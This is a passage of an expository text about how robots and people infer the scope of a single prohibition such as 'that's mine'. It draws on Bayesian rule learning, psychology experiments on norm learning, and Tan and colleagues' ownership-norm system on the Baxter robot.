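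Xu and Tenenbaum likewise find that the prior matters most when there has been only one example. They point out that a learner who gives every possible set of objects the same prior never generalises, because it always judges the best hypothesis to be the set containing only the examples. If the robot gives the same prior to all 524,288 sets that contain Ana's mug and applies the size principle, each of the other 19 objects has the same probability, about 0.47, of being covered by the rule. The robot then has no more reason to spare Ana's pen than an empty can.

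Equal priors over just the six rules are less harmful. With the size principle and Ana's reason, they give the pen a probability of 0.63 and the plate 0.17. But those priors aren't neutral either, because the designer chose the six rules. Xu and Tenenbaum call the structure of the hypothesis space perhaps the most important part of the prior.

### When the right rule is missing

Suppose the designer never thought of ownership, or left it out because a camera can't detect it. The remaining candidate rules are "this mug", "mugs", "red things" and "anything". With the old priors rescaled to add to 1, the size principle gives them posteriors of 0.73, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.02. Ana's "that's mine" doesn't change these posteriors, because it has the same low probability, 0.1, under all four rules and so cancels out.

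This robot puts the chance that Ana's blue pen is protected at 0.02 and the chance for the unowned red can at 0.09. Under equal likelihood the figures are 0.17 and 0.33, so it still rates the can as more likely to be protected than the pen. If Ana then stops it from binning the pen, the robot becomes *certain* that it may throw nothing away, even though it has updated correctly at every step, because only "anything" covers both a red mug and a blue pen.

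In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied this failure in a robot arm that learns when people push it. They argue that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't prevent the failure, because the robot estimates which of its hypotheses is correct without checking whether any of them is. In one of their examples, a person pushes the arm to keep a coffee mug upright, but the robot can only learn preferences about the mug's distance from the table. The usual learning method treats the pushes as information about that distance, so the robot learns a preference nobody has and the arm starts to oscillate.

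Their remedy is to have the robot estimate how well its best explanation accounts for the push, which they call situational confidence. For each push, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If someone wants the mug closer to the table and pushes the arm straight down, the real push is close to the smallest one, and confidence is high. If the arm gets lower only as a by-product of a mostly sideways push, confidence is low because the person probably wanted something else. The robot then scales its learning by the probability that its features can explain the push, so it learns as usual if that probability is 1 and keeps its earlier beliefs if it is 0. An earlier paper from the same project, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), reports that this significantly reduced unintended learning and didn't harm performance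 when the robot had the right feature.

With a spoken order, a robot could check how probable the words are under its best candidate rule, since there is no force to measure. For the robot that knows nothing about ownership, "that's mine" has a probability of only 0.1 under every rule it considers. A designer could also add a seventh candidate, "some rule not on this list", but she would have to guess how probable Ana's words are under a rule she hasn't thought of.

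One order is weak evidence for such a check, since people do say things that had a one in ten chance. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, where the robot mistakes a missing feature for noise if some hypothesis explains the input fairly well. Richer hypothesis spaces make this more likely, and the robot then needs much more input to discover the error. Even when the robot notices that a feature is missing, it doesn't know which one. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* warns that learning from a single correction is problematic in general, because one example is so little compared with all the features that could be missing. So a robot that concludes "I don't understand why she stopped me" has avoided learning something false, but it still doesn't know what to do with the pen.

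A robot can also have the right rule on its list but not know which objects it covers. It then has to combine its uncertainty about the rule and the object. Suppose the robot finds a blue notebook and thinks it is Ana's with probability 0.5, Ben's with probability 0.3 and nobody's with probability 0.2. With the size-principle posteriors, "Ana's things" contributes 0.64 × 0.5, "anyone's things" contributes 0.21 × 0.8, and "anything" adds 0.003, so the probability that the notebook is off limits is about 0.5. More certainty about the "Ana's things" rule would not help much here, because even if the robot knew that her things were off limits, the probability that the notebook is hers would still be only one half.

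### Letting a language model write the list

Designers used to write such lists of candidates by hand. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) proposed having a language model suggest hypotheses in ordinary words, then using a Bayesian calculation to reweigh them by a prior and a likelihood. For Ana's order, a model could add "things with coffee in them" or "things people are still using", neither of which is among the six.

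*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed version. Each hypothesis is a description in English with a short program that implements it. Running the program shows whether the hypothesis fits the evidence, which gives the likelihood. The prior favours short descriptions. The system keeps a small pool of hypotheses, and the language model revises some of them after each new example. The system then reweighs the pool, drops improbable hypotheses and duplicates probable ones.

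They tested it on 250 puzzles in which people see one example at a time and work out a hidden procedure for transforming lists of numbers. With only five proposals, the system predicted which puzzles people find hard far better than an earlier program that searched through up to 500,000 candidates for each new example. So a language model is good at proposing the few hypotheses worth weighing, at least for puzzles of this kind.

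Piriyakulkij and colleagues also report that language models on their own did not solve these puzzles or match human behaviour. This supports keeping the Bayesian step. But they deliberately left out models trained for long reasoning, so the result isn't evidence about the strongest current systems.

They aimed to model people, including people's mistakes, but a robot gains nothing by copying the mistakes. In one task, people who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stick with it even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. The system does the same, and the effect is stronger when its pool shrinks from 70 hypotheses to 20. A robot with a small pool could similarly settle on "Ana's things" after one reprimand and have no wider rule left to return to when Ben objects. Once "anyone's things" has dropped out of the pool, it can only come back if the language model proposes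 it again.

This method produces candidate rules more easily than it produces priors for them. A preference for short descriptions makes sense for number puzzles, but the shortest prohibition is often the broadest. "Don't throw away anything" is shorter than "Don't throw away Ana's things", but far less likely to be what anyone clearing a table wants. Length also can't separate "Ana's things" from "anyone's things", which determines whether the robot may throw away Ben's plate. A designer could ask a language model how common each norm is in households, but none of these experiments tested whether its answers would be accurate. They used tasks such as number puzzles, shape games and shopping, and none involved prohibitions.

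A language model might also estimate the likelihood of what people say. In a shopping task, Piriyakulkij and colleagues had no program that could check whether a customer's answer fitted a product, so they asked a language model. A robot could do the same to replace the invented probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for "that's mine". The shopping assistant found the preferred product more often than simpler prompting methods did, which shows that such estimates can be useful. It doesn't show that they match how often real speakers use a phrase.

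A language model can't make up for what the robot can't perceive. It can write "belongs to Ana" into a rule as easily as "is red", but the program that applies the rule still has to look up each object's owner, and someone must already have told the robot who that is.

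## How far people extend a rule

After one order from Ana, the probability that Ben's plate is off limits depends mostly on the priors the designer chose. Experiments on people are one place to look for better priors, because anyone who hears "Don't, that's mine" infers what else the robot should leave alone and will judge the robot accordingly.

Children face much the same problem as the robot. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an analysis of conversations between parents and young children, in which parents rarely taught moral rules explicitly. When they did, they mostly said things like "no!" or "don't!" So children have to work out most of a rule's scope for themselves.

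### Rules that nobody stated

Young children sometimes infer a rule without being given an order. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, had 48 three-year-olds in Germany watch an adult do something pointless, such as pushing an odd object across a table with a stick. A third of the children saw an adult who caught their eye and said "Look!" Another third saw a stranger at the next table deliberately do the same thing without addressing them. The rest saw the stranger do it by accident ("Oops!"). A puppet then moved the object in a different way, with much the same result, and the researchers noted whether the child protested. Each child did four such tasks.

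In this experiment the adult took the objects out of her own bag, so a child might have assumed they had a proper use. In a second experiment, 48 other children saw an adult find junk on a chair and throw it away before she took it out of a rubbish bag. The table gives the average number of tasks, out of four, in which a child protested.

| Objects | Adult showed the child | Stranger acted on purpose | Stranger acted by accident |
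|---|---|---|---|
| from the adult's bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| junk from a rubbish bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children protested more after a deliberate action than after an accident. Whether the adult had addressed them had no significant effect. All the children had practised correcting the puppet beforehand, so practice can't explain the difference.

Most children still said nothing in most tasks, perhaps because some were shy. The researchers also counted it as a protest when a child just demonstrated the adult's method or told the adult that the puppet was doing it differently. So not every protest was a claim about a rule, although some children used words like "must" and "wrong".

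The children extended the supposed rule to a new actor, but they didn't have to extend it to new objects. A child who heard Ana would probably tell off a second robot that reached for the same mug. Designers should hesitate to make robots this ready to infer rules, because nobody actually held the rule the children enforced. Such a robot might notice that Ana always puts her mug to the left of her plate and start correcting guests who don't.

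### Doing and allowing

The table of 20 objects does not show one way in which a prohibition can be too broad or too narrow. Suppose the robot has learned to leave Ana's things alone, and Ben, who is helping to clear up, sweeps her mug towards the bin. The robot can obey "Don't throw away Ana's things" by standing still, but "Ana's things must not end up in the bin" would require it to stop him. Psychologists call a rule *act-based* if it only forbids producing an outcome, and *consequence-based* if it also forbids letting the outcome happen.

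People tend to assume that a new rule is act-based. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments by Nichols and colleagues in which participants learned a rule from examples of somebody doing something that caused a certain outcome. The participants extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who had merely failed to prevent an outcome. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that one example was enough for this.

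Nichols and colleagues explain this by the size principle, which favours the narrower rule that fits the examples. A rule against causing an outcome is narrower than a rule against causing or allowing it. That explanation may be right for an experiment in which a researcher picked the example, but a reprimand like Ana's doesn't favour the narrower rule in this way. If people still assume that her rule is act-based, they must have expected an act-based rule before she spoke.

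Ayars and Nichols suggest where such an expectation could come from. People might be born with it, but they might also have noticed that most of the rules they know are act-based. A belief of this kind, about what rules are generally like, is an *overhypothesis*. They tested the idea in three studies:

- Participants learned either three act-based or three consequence-based rules, then met a new one. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome.
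- Participants who had learned three consequence-based rules were more likely to expect another than participants who had learned only one.
- Participants read examples of laws that punish only what people do on purpose, or of laws that punish accidents too. Those who had read about accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

The results show that experience can change the expectation, but not that experience created it, because an inborn expectation could also change after three counterexamples.

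The same mechanism could supply the priors that a single order leaves open. Suppose the robot has already learned three rules in this household, about other matters, and each protected everybody, not just the speaker. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple estimate of how likely the next rule is to follow the pattern, gives (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8. The robot could then split the 0.70 it gives to the two ownership rules into 0.56 for "anyone's things" and 0.14 for "Ana's things". If every fitting rule has equal likelihood, the probability that Ben's plate is off limits after Ana's reprimand rises from 0.48 to 0.77. If the three earlier rules had each protected only the speaker, that probability would be 0.20.

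These numbers are again invented, and Ayars and Nichols did not test expectations about ownership. Still, it seems better for a robot to learn how broad a household's rules usually are from the other rules in that household than to rely on a guess the designer made beforehand.

### Whom the rule binds

Partington and colleagues asked how people decide which group a rule applies to. Their 480 adult participants, recruited online, saw an island with about 100 Hibbles and Glerks, the same invented groups as in the poisonous-berry experiments. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video that singled out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, with the words "This is against the rule." They judged whether other islanders were breaking the rule too. The researchers varied only the share of the population that belonged to the four rule-breakers' group.

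| Rule-breakers' group, as a share of the island | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Prediction of a Bayesian model with equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | under 1% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

The model uses the size principle to compare two candidate rules, one covering only the rule-breakers' group and one covering everybody. If the group is half the population, each violation doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule. Starting from even odds, four violations make them 16 to 1, which leaves the wide rule a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. Adults shifted in the predicted direction, but they chose the wide rule far more often than the model predicts. Partington and colleagues call this an inclusive bias and leave its cause open.

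A fixed preference for wide rules would not produce these figures. If we treat the percentages as probabilities, the prior odds in favour of the wide rule would have to be about 240 to 1 in the first row, 10 to 1 in the second and 2 to 1 in the third. It seems more likely that people give the coincidence less weight than they would if they followed the size principle, perhaps because they don't assume that the four rule-breakers are a random sample of everyone the rule covers.

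The researchers repeated the 20% and 80% conditions with 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to everyone, including a visitor from elsewhere, in 24% of usable answers when the rule-breakers came from the small group and in 55% when they came from the large one. For five- and six-year-olds the figures were 62% and 58%, so the younger children mostly took the rule to be universal whichever group the rule-breakers came from.

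This result counts against the view that people automatically tie norms to groups. Supporters of that view point to experiments in which children hear that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks another, and then say it is not okay for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries. Both findings may be right, because people draw different conclusions from a general statement about a group than from a few individual violations. Ana's reprimand concerns an individual violation, so her listeners would probably expect the rule to apply to guests and other robots as well.

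However, the groups on the island consisted of people who had to obey the rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who hear Ana protect her own mug would extend the protection to Ben's plate.

### Cases that no rule mentions

Once the robot has settled on a rule, it still needs a closure principle, which is an assumption about how to treat objects the rule doesn't cover. *Natural liberty* allows whatever is not forbidden, while *residual prohibition* forbids whatever is not allowed.

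Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, predicted that people taught a list of prohibitions would infer that everything else is allowed, and that people taught a list of permissions would infer that everything else is forbidden. They reasoned that a teacher who knows the rules and wants to be informative saves time by giving the shorter list, which is the prohibitions if nearly everything is allowed and the permissions if nearly everything is forbidden.

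In several experiments, as predicted, people who had learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to treat the remaining actions as allowed, which suggests a bias towards liberty. The tendency was weaker when an action could do harm.

Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the test with 80 adults and tested 40 more on a version about obligations. Participants read about a farm with four barns, where the mice have a rule book with only two rules, one about the red barn and one about the yellow barn. They then rated, on scales from 1 to 6, whether a mouse was allowed, forbidden or obliged to visit the green barn.

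| The two rules | Green barn allowed | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| mice are allowed to visit red and yellow | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| mice must not visit red and yellow | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| mice must visit red and yellow | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

The first two rows show nearly opposite results. The third is less clear because adults who learned obligations rated the green barn as not forbidden, but their average rating for "allowed" was not significantly above the midpoint of 3.5. The ratings varied widely, so people may have disagreed.

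Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged four to six, using simpler wording. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said that the green barn was okay, and after two permissions, 23 of 34 said that it wasn't okay. After two obligations, 23 of 33 said that it wasn't okay, whereas adults leaned the other way. The researchers had planned for 120 children and were still collecting data, and the result for permissions just missed statistical significance. They suggest that young children may enforce norms more strictly, or that American adults may value free choice unusually highly once they have done their duty.

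The form of an instruction to a household robot therefore matters as well as its content. If someone says, "You may throw away the can and the newspaper", most people would expect the robot to leave Ana's mug alone, even though nobody mentioned it. If someone says, "Don't throw away the mug or the photograph", they would expect it to clear the rest. A designer who stores both instructions in one list of objects, with no default for unlisted ones, loses that difference.

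The farm study applies only partly to Ana's reprimand. Participants knew that the mice had a complete rule book, so the absence of a rule about the green barn was informative. Ana has not given the robot a complete list, and she said nothing about Ben's plate because the robot wasn't holding it. Throwing things away can also do lasting harm, and people are less inclined to assume that an action is allowed when it could cause harm.

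A closure principle can't determine the scope of her rule either, because the robot can apply one only after deciding which objects the rule covers. Under natural liberty, the robot is permitted to throw away Ben's plate if it takes the rule to cover "this mug", but not if it takes the rule to cover "anyone's things".

### When the speaker leaves the room

A prohibition would be of little use if it ended whenever the person who gave it left. Hertel, Kaminski and Tomasello (2014), in *Generalize or Personalize*, tested this with pet dogs, using words very close to Ana's. An experimenter put a treat in each of two dishes, one near the dog and one farther away. She stood behind the near dish and said "This is mine!" In practice rounds, she blocked any dog that approached it. In the test, the dog could take either treat without consequences.

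The researchers analysed 39 dogs, each with four trials per condition. The averages below show how often the dogs took the treat from the near dish.

| Condition | Near dish taken, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| no ban | 3.13 |
| the experimenter stayed | 1.28 |
| she left for five seconds and came back | 1.87 |
| another person took her place | 2.28 |

All the differences are statistically significant. Hertel and colleagues conclude that dogs attach a ban to the immediate situation as well as to the person who gave it, since a five-second absence was enough to weaken it. The ban still had some effect with a new person in the room, as the dogs took the near treat less often than when there was no ban.

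Other explanations remain possible. When the experimenter came back and stood behind the near dish again, a dog may have thought she was drawing attention to it. Dogs that faced this condition later in the session also disobeyed less, so some seem to have learned that the ban still applied after she had been away. In 61 trials the dogs took neither treat, most often while the experimenter stayed. This could have been obedience or fright.

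Human infants carry information over to new people more readily than dogs do, and this sometimes leads them to make mistakes. In an earlier experiment that Hertel and colleagues discuss, infants repeatedly saw an adult hide a toy in one place. When a different adult then hid it somewhere else, the infants kept searching in the first place, whereas dogs more often went to the right place once the adult changed.

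Ana would presumably expect her mug to stay off limits while she is in the kitchen. A robot that follows her order only until its current task ends would behave rather like the dogs. It would obey her while she watched, then throw the mug away the next time someone asked for a clear table.

### How close the experiments come to Ana's order

None of these learners received quite what Ana's robot received, which is one spoken order about one object.

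| Experiments | What the learner received | What the learner could extend it to |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | one action, with no prohibition | another actor |
| Nichols and colleagues | one or more violations of an unstated rule | other actions, and failures to prevent an outcome |
| Partington and colleagues | four violations of an unstated rule | members of other groups |
| Nichols and Gaus; Stegall and colleagues | general rules | an action no rule mentions |
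| Hertel and colleagues | a spoken "This is mine!", repeated many times | the speaker's absence, and a new person |

The dogs heard the words most similar to the robot's order, but they also had practice rounds, and the robot has to match the expectations of people rather than dogs. Nichols and colleagues used a single violation, which resembles a reprimand because the learner hears about one case and has to guess the rule. The rules about barns are verbal prohibitions, but they already state their scope. The iterated-learning experiments with poisonous berries used a bare "Don't", but they tested how binding it was, not how broadly it applied.

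So the evidence is better about some ways of extending a rule than about others. A designer has fair reason to assume that people will expect Ana's order to bind other actors, and some reason to assume that they won't expect the robot to guard her mug against Ben. None of these experiments varied whose property a ban protected, so the designer can't use them to choose a prior for "anyone's things".

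### Whether examples are enough

Most of these experiments belong to a larger argument about where norms come from. In *Rational rules*, Nichols argues that people acquire key parts of their moral systems through the same general-purpose statistical learning they use for words and categories. His opponents, the moral nativists, hold that much of this knowledge is inborn. They point out that people make fine distinctions that hardly anyone teaches children, such as between harm they intend and harm they merely foresee. Nativists argue that if the evidence children receive is too thin to produce these distinctions, the mind must supply them.

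According to May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, Nichols holds that children have enough evidence to learn a rule's scope, because they hear adults call many acts wrong and can learn from which acts adults object to. If adults object only to intended harm, the size principle favours a rule about intended harm, since intended harm is a subset of foreseen harm. If adults also object to harmful side effects, children can learn the wider rule.

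Nativists have several answers. A child who learns by comparing candidate rules must already have the concepts needed to state them, such as agent, intention, cause and wrong, and Nichols's theory takes these for granted. Showing that statistical learning *could* produce a rule doesn't show that children learn it that way, and most nativists claim only that such learning is improbable. Finally, the rules in the experiments are much simpler than the ones people live by. A prohibition on assault comes with provisions for self-defence, duress, provocation and honest mistakes, and it is hard to see how a few labelled violations could teach all of them.

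The first answer raises the same problem as the robot that lacked the concept of ownership and concluded that it may throw nothing away. This is a serious objection to a complete theory of how children learn. It matters less to a designer, who can give the robot the concept of an owner without knowing how children acquire it.

The complaint about complex rules is harder to avoid. May, who is sympathetic to the book, makes the related point that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, so a theory has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. He thinks people learn the exceptions partly from experience and partly by thinking about conflicts between rules. For example, children are told not to lie but learn over time that nobody punishes white lies and that hearing one rarely hurts.

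A robot can't safely learn its exceptions in the same way. To find out by trial and error when it may throw away Ana's things, it would have to throw some away and see whether she minded. She could tell it the most important exception, her own consent, in one sentence. For exceptions she never thinks to mention, it would need a designer who had thought of them or a way to ask her before it acts.

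## A robot that learns ownership rules

To learn from Ana, a robot needs to store the rule, its exceptions and the owner of each object. Tan and colleagues built a system with a separate store for each and ran it on Baxter, a two-armed research robot. They presented it at a conference in 2019, before language models could supply a robot with everyday knowledge about who owns what.

### Three stores

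The first store holds norms, written in a short code such as `forbid trash if ownedBy any`, where "any" means any person the robot knows about. A condition can refer to an object's owner, its colour, the area it is in, or something else a robot can easily perceive. The norms only forbid actions. The robot assumes it may do whatever they don't forbid, an assumption called the closure principle of natural liberty.

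The second store holds permissions for specific objects. The robot learns norms from these permissions, but it also checks them before it acts and treats them as exceptions to the norms. Tan and colleagues give the example of a robot that may handle all of Blake's possessions except his favourite pencil.

For each object, the third store lists people and the probability that each owns it. The probabilities can add up to more than 1, because an object can have several owners.

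Tan and colleagues separate owners from norms because lawyers often treat ownership as a collection of rights and duties that different people may hold in different circumstances.

When the robot isn't sure who owns an object, it calculates the probability that a norm applies. Suppose Alexis is the only person it knows and it is 75% sure that a wallet is hers. The norm `forbid trash if ownedBy any` evaluates to 0.75. The user sets the threshold for obedience. At 0.5 the robot leaves the wallet alone, and at 0.9 it throws the wallet away.

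A wide rule works better when the robot is unsure who owns an object. Suppose a pen on the table has a probability of 0.40 of being Ana's and 0.35 of being Ben's, and can't belong to both. The probability that the pen is covered by the rule is 0.75 for "anyone's things" but only 0.40 for "Ana's things". With a threshold of 0.5, a robot following the narrow rule throws the pen away, even though Ana is its most likely owner.

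The system has no such probabilities for the norms themselves. Each norm is either in the store or not, whereas the Bayesian calculation for Ana's table gave all six candidate rules some probability.

### Four ways to change the rules

An instruction can forbid or allow something, and it can concern one object or state a general rule. Tan and colleagues wrote an algorithm for each of the four combinations. All four use the same search, which starts from a rule, adds conditions to it, and keeps only the best few versions at each step.

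Algorithm 1 handles a ban on one object. It starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything, then looks for conditions that exempt as many allowed objects as possible but not the banned one. Suppose the robot may not throw away Ana's red mug but may throw away a red can that nobody owns. "Red things" scores badly because it also covers the can, while "Ana's things" and "things that someone owns" both score perfectly. If the best score is good enough, the system adds the rule and deletes any rules that have become redundant.

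When the robot gets permission for one object, Algorithm 2 takes each rule that covers the object, looks for a narrower version that still covers it but includes few or no banned objects, and cuts that version out of the rule. Suppose the robot has a rule against throwing away anyone's things, only Ana's mug is on its list of banned objects, and Ben says it may throw away his plate. "Ben's things" covers the plate and no banned object, so the robot could cut out everything Ben owns, and his pen would lose its protection too. Liang and colleagues' coding agents made the same mistake when they turned one permission into a standing rule.

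Algorithm 3 handles a stated prohibition. Suppose Ana says "Don't throw away my things", but she earlier let the robot throw away her newspaper, which was on the floor. The rule as she stated it would cover the newspaper, so the algorithm might narrow it to "Ana's things on the table". If no version scores well enough, the system doesn't add the rule. It can therefore discard an explicit prohibition, which seems risky when the earlier permissions may have been one-off favours.

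Algorithm 4 handles stated permissions. If Ben says "You can throw away red things", the robot should detect that this conflicts with the ban on throwing away Ana's red mug. It might narrow the permission to "Ben's red things", then exempt those from every prohibition that covers them.

Because Algorithm 3 can only add conditions, the robot can narrow a rule that someone gives it directly but can't broaden it. "Don't throw away my things" can become "Don't throw away my things on the table", but never "Don't throw away anyone's things". This follows from Tan and colleagues' assumption that speakers don't add specifics when they mean something more general. The robot can still learn the broader rule, but it needs more prohibitions. If Ben objects when it picks up his plate, Algorithm 1 starts again from the rule without conditions and may settle on "anyone's things".

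Algorithm 1 can't distinguish between the candidate rules from a single bare "Don't". If the robot has no allowed objects to compare with the mug, all six rules for Ana's table score perfectly, including "anything". The published algorithm doesn't specify how the search chooses between rules with the same score. The priors made that choice in the Bayesian calculation, but here it depends on a detail of the program that its programmers may not have recognised as an assumption about households.

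### Guessing who owns what

A norm about Ana's things is of little use if the robot knows only that the mug is hers. Tan and colleagues' system therefore predicts the owners of other objects from the ones people have claimed. It uses three features:

- the object's position in space
- its colour
- how recently each person handled it

The robot predicts ownership with kernel logistic regression, which gives an object a high probability of belonging to Ana if it resembles objects known to be hers. The robot has a separate model for each person, so it can predict two owners for one object. The method is based on how people who enter an unfamiliar office assume that the things on a desk belong to whoever sits there.

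The robot can also infer an owner from a ban. If it knows that it mustn't throw away owned things, and someone stops it from throwing away an object, then the object probably belongs to somebody. Tan and colleagues use Bayes' rule for this:

P(Ana owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | Ana owns it) × P(Ana owns it) ÷ P(forbidden)

The blue notebook is Ana's with probability 0.5, Ben's with probability 0.3 and nobody's with probability 0.2. If the robot's only norm is not to throw away anything that someone owns, the norm covers the notebook with probability 0.8. Once the robot is told not to throw the notebook away, the probability that it is Ana's rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and the probability that it is Ben's rises to 0.375.

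The result depends heavily on which norms the robot already has:

| Norms the robot has | Probability that the notebook is Ana's, after the ban |
|---|---|
| "anyone's things" | 0.625 |
| "Ana's things" | 1 |
| "anyone's things" and "blue things" | 0.5 |
| "blue things" | 0.5 |

In the last two rows, the ban doesn't change the probability because the notebook's colour already explains the ban. The second row shows a weakness in the formula, which leaves out who spoke. If Ben says only "Don't", a robot whose single norm protects Ana's things becomes certain that the notebook is hers, though Ben's objection would be good evidence that it is his.

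### A missing owner or a missing rule?

If the robot is given a ban on an object it thinks is unowned, somebody may own the object after all, or the robot may be missing a rule. Tan and colleagues would ideally have used Bayesian inference over rules and owners together, but they saw no principled way to choose the priors for rules. For the same reason, the probability for Ben's plate could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.83.

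After a ban, the robot looks for new rules only if more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with its current rules. Otherwise it keeps those rules and uses the ban to update its beliefs about the owner.

This makes the robot quick to learn rules at first and slower later. A robot without rules expects everything to be allowed, so when it hears its first ban, 100% of the instructions it has received conflict with what it expects. Suppose that after 20 instructions that fit its rules, Ana tells it to keep the red can, which she wants for a craft project. One conflict in 21 is under 5%, so the robot decides that the can probably has an owner. It has no condition for "things someone needs", so it couldn't have learned the real reason, but it now also has a false belief about who owns the can.

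The system also guards against circular reasoning. If it trained its ownership predictions on owners it had inferred from its rules, and then learned new rules from those predictions, it would become too confident in both. So it uses its predictions to help infer owners from bans, but it doesn't use those inferred owners to train its predictions or learn rules.

### What the simulations measured

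Tan and colleagues tested the system in the simulation that Ana's table is modelled on. It had 20 blocks and three agents as owners, and the results were averaged over 100 trials. Blocks with the same owner lay close together. On average, agents handled their own blocks every 10 seconds and other agents' blocks every 1,000 seconds. Each block was randomly given one of four colours, so colour did not indicate the owner.

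The robot had to learn three norms:

- don't throw away anything that someone owns
- don't pick up anything that agent 2 owns
- don't collect anything red

In the first experiment, the robot received permissions for some or all of the blocks. In the condition with uncertain owners, its confidence about who owned each block was only 40 to 80%. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the learned rules, followed by their F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Precision is the share of cases forbidden by the learned rules that are actually forbidden, and recall is the share of actually forbidden cases that the learned rules forbid.

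| Share of blocks with permissions | Owners certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.889 / 0.840 |
| half | 0.945 / 0.875 | 0.842 / 0.724 |
| a quarter | 0.787 / 0.523 | 0.761 / 0.519 |

The paper's text gives the middle share as 75%, but its results table gives 0.50. The table is probably right, since the discussion of the results also refers to 50%.

A robot that learns nothing and allows everything scores 0.583 for accuracy and 0 for F1. Its accuracy is low because it wrongly allows throwing away 15 of the 20 blocks, though it correctly allows picking up 15 and, on average, collecting 15.

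The bottom row looks less impressive against a slightly less naive baseline. A robot that picked up and collected everything but never threw anything away would judge 15 blocks correctly for each action, for an accuracy of 0.75. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks, the learned rules beat that by less than four percentage points, or by about one point when the owners are uncertain. Their F1 scores are clearly better, since this baseline would get only about 0.29. So the permissions for five blocks taught the robot something, but less than the gap between 0.583 and 0.787 suggests.

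The learned rules can also give the right answer for most blocks while differing from the true norms. When Tan and colleagues read the rules, they found that the meanings roughly matched if the robot knew the owners and had permissions for at least half the blocks. With fewer permissions or uncertain owners, the meanings tended to differ considerably. Tan and colleagues point out that a person could then correct the robot by stating the actual rule.

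The second experiment tested ownership prediction. The robot learned the true owners and permissions for half the blocks and predicted the owners of the rest, with an accuracy of 0.904 and an F1 score of 0.757. When it also inferred ownership from bans, using rules it had learned from the permissions, these figures changed only slightly, to 0.897 and 0.747. This shows that the inference doesn't interfere with the rest of the system, but not that it helps, because each ban came with the owner's name and left little to infer. Tan and colleagues report that the system infers the right owners when it receives bans alone, but they omit the figures because the result follows from the formula.

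### Learning on the job

The third experiment is closer to the situation at Ana's table. The robot had to throw away or collect all the blocks without knowing the norms or the owners beforehand. Whenever it wrongly acted or held back, a simulated teacher gave it the true permissions and, if a relevant norm depended on ownership, the true owner. When the teacher said nothing, the robot assumed its prediction was correct and stored it as another example. That assumption is reasonable if the teacher never misses a mistake, but real users correct fewer mistakes.

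| Task | Mistakes by the robot | Mistakes if it allows everything | Mistakes if it refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| collect all blocks | 6.30 | 8.75 | 11.25 |
| throw away all blocks | 6.32 | 15 | 5 |

Tan and colleagues report the first two columns of mistakes, and the last column follows from the norms. In the collecting task, the robot must not take agent 2's five blocks or the red blocks among the other 15 (3.75 on average). That leaves an average of 11.25 blocks that it should have collected. In the throwing task, the robot may throw only the five unowned blocks.

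The robot made 28% fewer mistakes than the permissive baseline in the collecting task and 58% fewer in the throwing task. But a robot that refused to throw anything away would have made even fewer. Nobody would want such a robot, but it does well because the count treats leaving rubbish on the table as just as bad as throwing away someone's property. The robot's advantage over the permissive baseline therefore partly reflects how badly that baseline does when people own three quarters of the objects.

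After the 20 blocks, the learned rules had an accuracy of 0.975 in the collecting task and 0.877 in the throwing task. Ownership accuracy was 0.344 after the collecting task, because the teacher named owners only for agent 2's blocks.

### "No Baxter, that's mine!"

None of these experiments tested what a robot learns from one reprimand. The closest evidence is a three-scene video of the physical robot.

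In the first scene, a user, Xuan, asks Baxter to clear the workspace. When the robot tries to throw away a red object, Xuan says, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The system takes this as a norm, an object-specific permission and an ownership claim. It then finishes the task without touching the other red objects, which it correctly predicts are also Xuan's.

This looks like the behaviour Ana would want, but a robot that had learned "red things" would have spared the same objects, because Xuan's things were red. Putting someone else's red block on the table, or a blue one of Xuan's, would have distinguished a rule about ownership from one about colour.

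The second scene shows more clearly what the robot learned. The robot refuses to throw away Xuan's object for a second user, Jake, then gives in once Jake claims the object as his alone. If it had learned not to throw away anyone's things, it would still have refused after Jake's claim, because the object would then have been his. It must therefore have learned the narrower rule of not throwing away Xuan's things, and Tan and colleagues confirm that the norm was specific to the first user.

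So after one reprimand, the robot protects only what the speaker owns. At Ana's table, it would put the probability that Ben's plate is off limits at 0, even if it knew for certain that the plate was Ben's, whereas the Bayesian calculation gave 0.22 or 0.48. This is because the robot interprets "that's mine" as a rule about the speaker's things before any learning algorithm has compared the alternatives. The paper doesn't explain how the system gets from the sentence to the rule.

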